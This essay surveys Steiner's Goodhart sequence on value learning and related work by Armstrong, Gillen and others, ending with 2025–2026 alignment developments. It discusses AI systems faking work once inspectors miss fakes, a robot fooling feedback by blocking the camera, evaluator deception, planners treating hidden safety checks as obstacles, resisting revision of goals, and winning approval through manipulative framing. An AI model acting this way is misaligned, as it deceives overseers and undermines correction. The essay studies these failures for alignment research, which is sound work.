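Part of the answer is that models don't always disagree about unfamiliar situations. A situation is off-distribution if it is unlike the ones the AI learned from, and outside the domain of validity if reasonable models disagree about it. A new vaccine is off-distribution, but nearly every model of what people want rates it as good. Steiner often treats the two concepts as the same, and his position is stronger when he relies only on disagreement. The AI can then rank new options by how much the models disagree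 about them.

The reader agreed with Steiner about situations picked because they distort human judgment. Steiner wouldn't trust his own verdict on cases "chosen specifically so that Charlie's evaluations are really weird", and would want a trustworthy AI to look at them and stay away. This advice still applies despite the objection, because it is about how hard the AI searches for extremes, and an AI can search less hard even when all its options are new.

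Agreement is also imperfect evidence. A reader of the fourth post suggested training several networks from different random starting points and treating as safe the situations to which they assign similar values. But networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, and would then agree about a situation that isn't safe. And if the models disagree strongly about every available option, a preference for agreement gives little guidance. The AI can ask people, but Demski notes that at some point further questions aren't worth asking, and some disagreement will remain.

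### Steiner and Armstrong

Steiner says the central ideas are more Armstrong's than his own. They include the ideas that human preferences are underdefined, that part of Goodhart's law comes from this, and that people may simply pick a resolution that seems good to them. Armstrong also supplied the idea of model splintering. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he explains that a word like "happiness" describes features that usually occur together, and that the model splinters when they stop doing so. A drug might make people smile and report contentment while they lost interest in their friends and work. An AI told to increase happiness would then have to decide which of these features mattered.

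Steiner says he is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of humans with existing tools, and more interested in new methods that would learn the whole structure of those models. According to the reader who raised the off-distribution objection, Armstrong thinks the end product has to be a utility function, because an agent that maximizes one is in reflective equilibrium, meaning it has no reason to change its own goals.

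In an invented example, one model rates outcome A at 10 and outcome B at 0, and a second model rates them the other way round. An AI judges each option by the lower of its expected scores under the two models. A and B each get 0, but a coin flip between them gets 5, because its expected score is 5 under both models. So the AI flips the coin, but if it lands on A, the score drops back to 0 and the AI would rather flip again. The AI therefore has a reason to commit in advance to accepting the result, or to rewrite its rule.

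The AI could avoid this by taking the minimum for each outcome before averaging. The coin flip then gets 0, like A and B, and the rule is an ordinary utility function. People would have built that function from several acceptable models, and it would not be anyone's True Values, so Steiner could accept it without giving up his argument. He would still have to let the AI revise it as it learned more about people's meta-preferences, and an agent that maximizes a fixed function may resist revision.

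### Later versions of the same caution

Roger Dearnaley called the sequence "excellent" and said that his own work reaches about the same conclusions. He would treat human values as the subject of a soft science and, like a sensible engineer, refuse to trust any model outside the range in which experiments support it. Unlike Steiner, he regards this caution as Bayesian. His January 2024 LessWrong post connects Goodhart's law with Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability) and with the look-elsewhere effect, the tendency of a wide search to turn up impressive results by chance. The look-elsewhere effect applies to the meal because a rating of 1,000 is less impressive if the AI has searched a million recipes for the highest rating any model would give.

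In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen (2025) borrows a method from machine learning, where researchers keep back some data to check whether a system has learned a real pattern or only memorized its examples. Gillen would describe a goal in several overlapping ways and hide some of them from the planner. If the goal is hot coffee on the desk in five minutes, the hidden checks might be that the house stays quiet and that the number of people in it doesn't change. The AI would shut down if its plan failed these checks.

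Steiner's approach compares all the available models, and a strong optimizer that can see them all may find a plan that exploits a mistake they share. A check gives independent evidence if the planner doesn't know about it, but Gillen expects a planner that does know to treat it as an obstacle. He proposes giving the AI a conditional goal, such as making the coffee if the goal is correctly specified and shutting down otherwise. The AI would then have a reason to seek an accurate test, much as a patient wants an accurate medical result. Gillen concedes that writing this condition into an advanced AI could be very difficult.

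A commenter objected that people call a surprising plan clever when they like the result and Goodharting when they don't, so a system that blocks one will block the other. Gillen answered that hidden checks do no harm if they contain only things people actually want. But one of his examples, that the AI should use the kettle in the kitchen, describes how people expect coffee to be made and would rule out a better way of making it.

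## Three kinds of AI design tested against Steiner's criteria

Gillen's hidden checks are one way to build caution into a particular AI. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner looks at three much broader families of designs and asks whether each one would

- respond to the broad spectrum of human values,
- let people express their meta-preferences about how it interprets them,
- be cautious about pushing the world off-distribution, and
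- avoid obviously bad results.

Steiner warns that this is "not a sketch of a solution to the alignment problem". The criteria are meant to help people think about how value learning could go wrong, and a design could do well on all four even if nobody knows how to build it.

None of the three families keeps many models of a person and compares them, although Steiner describes value learning that way throughout the sequence. He says the many models were largely a theoretical convenience. Physicists work out how a nuclear chain reaction depends on the concentration of uranium-235, but a reactor's operators control the reaction with control rods rather than by changing that concentration. Similarly, an AI could avoid the failures that the many-models picture describes without containing many models.

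| Criterion | Costly supervision | Limits on effects | Imitation of human reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad values | Yes, with enough effort | Says little | Yes |
| Meta-preferences | Disputed | Only through a few settings | A restricted but important set |
| Caution | Usually | Yes | Yes, through imitated judgment |
| Obviously bad results | Avoids them while people understand the AI | Says little about familiar situations | Better than humans |

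These verdicts are Steiner's estimates. He supports them with arguments and a few examples, because nobody had a complete system of any of the three kinds to test.

### Paying for supervision

The dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before handing out any fish. Steiner describes this as beating Goodhart's law by hitting it "with your wallet". The equivalent for an AI is an evaluation that is harder to fake than to pass honestly.

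Suppose an AI earns 100 points for an approved plan, but loses 30 points if it does the work honestly and 5 if it fakes the work. If inspectors catch a share p of the fakes, and a caught fake earns nothing, honest work nets 70 points on average and faking nets 95 − 100p. Honest work scores higher as long as the inspectors catch more than a quarter of the fakes. If the AI gets better at hiding its fakes and the share caught falls to a tenth, faking nets 85 points, and further training will encourage faking. This is why supervision can work for a long time and then, as Steiner puts it, fail "dramatically" once people no longer understand what the AI is doing.

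Even simple systems can reach that point. In an early experiment with human feedback, people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball. The robot put its hand between the camera and the ball, and this fooled them. A second camera angle would have helped, but there is no equivalent for checking a plan for a national economy.

Interpretability tools, which translate an AI's internal workings into terms people understand, could help people supervise more capable AIs. Steiner expects the translation to get harder as the AI's model of the world gets more complicated. A good translation also depends on how people want things explained to them, so building the tool requires solving many of the problems of value learning. Designers would then have to check whether both the tool and the AI respect people's meta-preferences.

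Supervision can cover a broad range of values because people can give feedback on almost anything. But their feedback covers much less if they only judge the plans the AI proposes. For example, villagers who can only rate three designs for a large hospital can't reveal that they wanted several small clinics.

Steiner is undecided about meta-preferences. Direct feedback might make them less necessary by teaching the AI to treat a rating as a practical guide to what people want, instead of trying to get the button pressed. But even if this works, the AI may never learn how people want it to reason about them. It might give the addict good advice in every case somebody checked without learning that he regards his craving as an illness.

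Caution also depends on the supervisors. People usually object when their surroundings become strange, but Steiner allows that this reaction may fail in edge cases. If a change makes people less likely to object, a lack of objections is not evidence that the change was safe.

### Limiting what an AI does

The second family includes proposals to avoid side effects, to optimize only mildly, and to keep an AI from gaining too much power. Steiner discusses one example, the quantilizer, in "Goodhart Ethology". It considers the sort of plans that come up in everyday life, keeps those that score above a cutoff, and chooses one of them at random.

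If one everyday plan in a million is a disaster with a deceptively high score, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% will pick it at most once in 10,000 tries. An AI that always takes the highest score could pick it every time. The protection weakens with repetition, since three such choices in a row produce a course of action that random choices among everyday plans would produce only once in a million attempts. Steiner also thinks a random choice from the top 1% is too weak for problems that humans find hard.

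These methods fit the criterion of caution, and most of them completely rule out certain ways of leaving familiar conditions. Steiner points out that this could be a serious drawback if people want to renovate the galaxy. The methods do little to address harms that occur in familiar conditions, such as an ordinary fraud.

Designers might therefore have one part of the system keep the world close to what people know and another screen out obviously bad plans. But Steiner can't find a part to handle meta-preferences, because people "can have preferences about the operation of the whole AI".

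Suppose an AI scores each plan like this:

score = value of the task − λ × amount of change to the world

Anyone can understand λ, and the AI will respond at once if they raise it. But a user might object that the AI counts rearranging a room as a bigger change than persuading the room's owner to leave her church. No value of λ will fix that, because the objection is to how the AI measures change. A separate module might learn about the objection, but it would have to rewrite the part that measures side effects, and perhaps the part that decides what is obviously bad. Steiner concludes that the designers can still divide the work, but they have to ask whether every part can respond to how people want to be modelled. The methods in this family respond very well within a narrow range, but changing their settings can't turn one method into a completely different one.

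### Imitating human reasoning

An AI in the third family would imitate human patterns of thought, "except faster, longer, and better". Steiner admits that such an AI would be hard to build, but he thinks it would do "pretty well". It would care about the many things that humans care about and judge extremes as a human would. It would also be better than humans at avoiding obviously bad results, though he doesn't consider this strong praise.

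Designs that imitate humans face a tradeoff between capability and human-likeness. In "Goodhart Ethology", Steiner imagines a successful version that predicts what a person would do, at roughly human level but much faster. Its designers combine many such predictions into a larger system that solves one important problem, perhaps that of helping to design a better value learner. They would have to avoid optimizing the pieces' output too hard, which might leave the larger system's abilities modest by superhuman standards.

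Designers who want a more capable system can make the pieces cleverer or the arrangement larger. A cleverer piece has to go beyond the human examples it learned from, so nobody knows whether it still reasons like a person. In a larger arrangement, the members may not serve the interests of the whole, a problem with bureaucracies that Steiner notes in a later comment, so ten thousand imitations of a kind man could form an organization that isn't kind. Competition would push designers toward more capability anyway, because a rival less concerned with human-likeness could build a stronger system.

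Absolute Goodhart requires putting the human utility function inside the AI. Steiner argues that imitation cannot do this because there is no such function. The designers have to decide what counts as "better" reasoning, and people's meta-preferences about reasoning can conflict. A man who thinks for a thousand years may reach conclusions that he would have rejected at the start, and someone has to decide whether that was progress.

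Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs can safely be less human-like if nobody makes them optimize extremely hard. If so, designers could combine imitation with the limits of the second family, although they would still give up some capability.

### Six unsolved questions

Steiner ends the sequence with six questions that anyone building a value learner would have to answer. He is optimistic about making progress on most of them and calls them "really hard" but "not impossible".

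The first two are about finding preferences inside an AI's picture of the world. The first is how designers can get an AI to form models that represent people as agents, or pick such models out of a larger one. A system may predict a city's traffic very well by treating commuters as a fluid, but nobody could tell from it where anyone wanted to go. The second is how the AI can compare preferences across different descriptions of the world, such as the two models behind Steiner's liking for dancing and for sugar.

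Three more questions concern what the AI learns from people. It has to elicit their meta-preferences and use them to change how it learns. If the addict explains that he disowns his craving, some part of the AI that used to treat his purchases as wants must start to treat them differently. Steiner also asks how simple the AI's starting state can be while still allowing it to learn that humans are the things whose values matter. A kitchen camera also records a dog and a thermostat, and both can be modelled as wanting something. The third question is what kind of feedback the AI will need, and whether people can build the infrastructure to supply it at a practical cost.

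The last question is how the AI should plan with the values it has inferred. It could plan within the simplified models in which people have preferences, but a plan might exploit details those models leave out. If it plans in its own more detailed terms instead, it needs a way to translate the preferences into them. Steiner also asks how the AI could stay consistent if its actions can change its own hardware, including the memory that stores those preferences.

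### Steiner's later posts

In December 2022 Steiner began a series of short "hot takes". In the seventh, dated 8 December, he advises researchers to talk less about "the human's utility function", which he calls "junk food for alignment research". Researchers often assume such a function for convenience and expect to generalize their results later. Steiner thinks this leads them to solve the wrong problem, because a real value learner must learn something more like "a trustworthy process".

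One commenter objected that humans are predictable physical systems, so some function, however messy, must describe what they do. Steiner answered that allowing messier functions doesn't make any of them the unique human one. Another exchange in the thread shows why even a messy function may not fit if it is the usual kind, which gives each option a fixed value. If somebody picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no such function can reproduce all three choices.

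Four days later, in the ninth take, Steiner considered three methods of supervising AI: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings; iterated amplification, in which people and AI assistants work together to train stronger assistants; and debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge. Some researchers thought these methods already achieved outer alignment, meaning that they gave an AI the right goal. Steiner objected that all three reward claims that people find "convincing and palatable", whether or not they are true. He did not consider a method a solution if it works only when humans become rational.

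A reader doubted that this was so dangerous, since any half-reasonable supervisor would discourage an AI from killing everyone. Steiner replied that such a supervisor would only discourage "getting caught killing everyone". But he agreed that an AI which never learned to seize control of its own reward would probably not kill everyone, and would go back to deceiving its evaluators. The reader was content with that, because people who are alive and in charge can correct their mistakes through iteration and regulation. Steiner wanted the AI to have an incentive to do the best things, which is a much higher standard. They disagreed largely about whether people would notice what had gone wrong.

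Steiner's *How to solve deception and still fail* (October 2023) assumes that deception has been solved. An AI can still get people to approve a bad plan by telling them true things in the right order. It need not intend to manipulate anyone, because training that rewards convincing plans will select for this. Like King Midas's wish, some approved plans will be bad because people didn't think of something they would have cared about at once.

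Steiner anticipates the question of how a plan can be bad if people honestly approve of it and True Values don't exist, and he again answers with Relative Goodhart. Present approval is one source of evidence about what people value, along with their behaviour, the brain activity that accompanies liking, healthy self-reflection, the views of their communities, and what they will approve of later. An AI that optimizes for present approval can make it diverge from all the other sources.

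A plan can also be bad because of how it tells the AI to go on learning. Steiner compares a self-modifying AI to water running downhill, and doesn't want it to end up in the Atlantic Ocean, because so many rivers flow there that the AI would have lost most of the information about where it started. So it isn't always reassuring when an AI reaches similar values from several starting points, since an AI that would have reached the same values by studying ants hasn't learned much from humans.

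One reader expected the owners of an honest AI to begin by asking it which questions they would regret asking. This could catch many Midas-like mistakes, but an AI selected for convincing answers would give a convincing answer to that question too. Another reader argued that no AI can avoid misleading people altogether, because any statement will make some of their expectations less accurate. It can only avoid misleading them in ways they consider important, which requires understanding their values. This makes honesty as hard to assign to a separate part of the system as meta-preferences are.

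In a later comment, Steiner says that ethics doesn't "hit back" when an AI gets it wrong. A bridge built on bad physics falls down, but an AI can honestly mistake a systematic human flaw for something that people value, and win their approval by exploiting it. Checks for AIs that scheme against their developers wouldn't catch this AI, because it has no hidden plan.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

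Steiner doubted that language models could act on the meta-preferences they state so well. In *Supervised learning and self-modeling*, written when GPT-3 was his example of a language model, he had considered a way to get them to do so. The model would answer ethical questions, judge its own answers, and learn from the judgments. He didn't think this would work, because training would put strong pressure on the model to exploit its own judgments, but he thought it would be "really cool to see tried".

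Anthropic now does something similar. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out in detail the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have. The company uses the document directly in training, including to create synthetic data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). A written description of good conduct can therefore change the model itself, which is more than Steiner expected from this kind of method.

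This only partly meets Steiner's criterion, since the constitution expresses a company's wishes about its AI, not users' wishes about how it interprets them. The addict still has to explain himself in conversation, and the model may change what it writes to him without changing how it represents him. Steiner does favour giving models values of their own. In a comment on his profile page, he asks why developers train "helpful-only" models at all if they are relying on an AI's sense of its proper purpose to prevent misuse.

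Recent experiments on feedback support Steiner's worry about flawed supervisors. Researchers simulated benign and biased users, collected 20,000 of their interactions with an assistant, and used them to train it further. The assistant became more dishonest even when only 10% of the users were biased. In a separate test, making 1% of the examples in an ordinary training task misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. The users were simulated, so the exact threshold may not carry over to real ones. But a company that relied on costly supervision would have to keep nearly all flawed feedback out of training. Other researchers have found that the preference data used to train language models already reward flattery.

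A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thinks that "Goodhart's Law is a poor description of reality" if AI models are already roughly aligned. The commenter expects each generation of models to help align the next, in a process that would then reinforce itself. The older model would evaluate the newer one, and developers would train the newer one on those evaluations and on probes, simple tests that read a model's internal activity. Others have also become more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

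Good behaviour so far is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because it comes mostly from cases that people can check. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. That was a real advance, but OpenAI measured success by human approval. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers have met only the easy version of the problem, in which they can readily verify that a misaligned model is misaligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes misbehaviour on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and predicts less of it when programmers work closely with a model on typical tasks. The commenter's plan depends on the hard cases, where the older model would have to notice mistakes that people can't.
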